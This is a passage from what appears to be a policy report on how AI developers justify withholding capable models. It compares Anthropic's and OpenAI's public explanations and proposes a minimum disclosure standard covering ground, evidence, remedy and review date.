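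An independent auditor with access to company records could investigate motive much better than a tester. Capacity forecasts and the dates of filter tests would be more useful for this than another benchmark. Schneier and Lie want internationally coordinated audits, mandatory publication of overall performance figures, and funded access for academic researchers. No audit of Anthropic's April decision appears to be public. An auditor whom the developer chooses and pays would have a reason to be lenient. The auditor might also find evidence of several motives without being able to tell which one mattered most.

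Employees can disclose disagreements that no outside test would detect. Drake Thomas of Anthropic wrote publicly that early drafts of the Mythos Preview system card were blunter about how inadequate the company's safety processes would be for superintelligence, though he thought the published version still conveyed that concern relatively well. But an employee may know only part of a decision, and readers can't check anonymous accounts such as those Anthropic and OpenAI staff gave in November. The best evidence that cost influenced the Mythos decision is still the draft Anthropic published by accident.

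### A minimum public explanation

A developer that withholds a model could publish a short statement of its reason, the evidence for it, what would resolve the problem, and when it will review the decision. This is this report's suggestion, not an existing standard.

Under "ground", the developer would say whether it is withholding the model because of its capabilities, because it is unfinished, or both, and whether cost or capacity also played a part. It would also say whether it would release an equally capable model that behaved better. The evidence would include a comparison with the best model already available, the failures and false alarms, and who outside the company had tested the model and for how long. If some results were too dangerous to publish, the developer would describe them in general terms.

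The remedy is whatever would end the restriction, with a measurable standard where possible. On the review date, the developer would report whether its reason still applied, but it wouldn't have to release the model that day.

| | Anthropic on Mythos Preview, April 2026 | OpenAI on GPT-6 Astra, August and September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ground | Mainly cyber capability, with no public account of how much capacity mattered | Possible, then confirmed, Critical cyber capability, and unfinished safeguards |
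| Evidence | Comparisons with Opus 4.6, a few repaired flaws and outside tests, but no overall false-alarm rate | At first only that OpenAI couldn't rule out the Critical level, then detailed test results by the release |
| Remedy | Filters, which Anthropic would try first on an Opus model, with no required success rate | Stronger safeguards, with no earlier published standard for a Critical model |
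| Review date | A progress report within 90 days, but no date for reconsidering access | Apparently none, though OpenAI released the model within four weeks |

Anthropic came closest to a review date. On 22 May, about halfway through the 90 days, it published an initial update that covered the programme's progress but not how close the filters were to being ready.

Both companies could have filled most of these gaps without helping an attacker. For example, if OpenAI had announced in August what share of attacks Astra's safeguards had to stop, outsiders could have compared that number with the results in September. The reason for withholding a model would be the hardest part to check, because a company could leave out a commercial motive. But its statement would be on record if an auditor, an employee or another misplaced draft later contradicted it.
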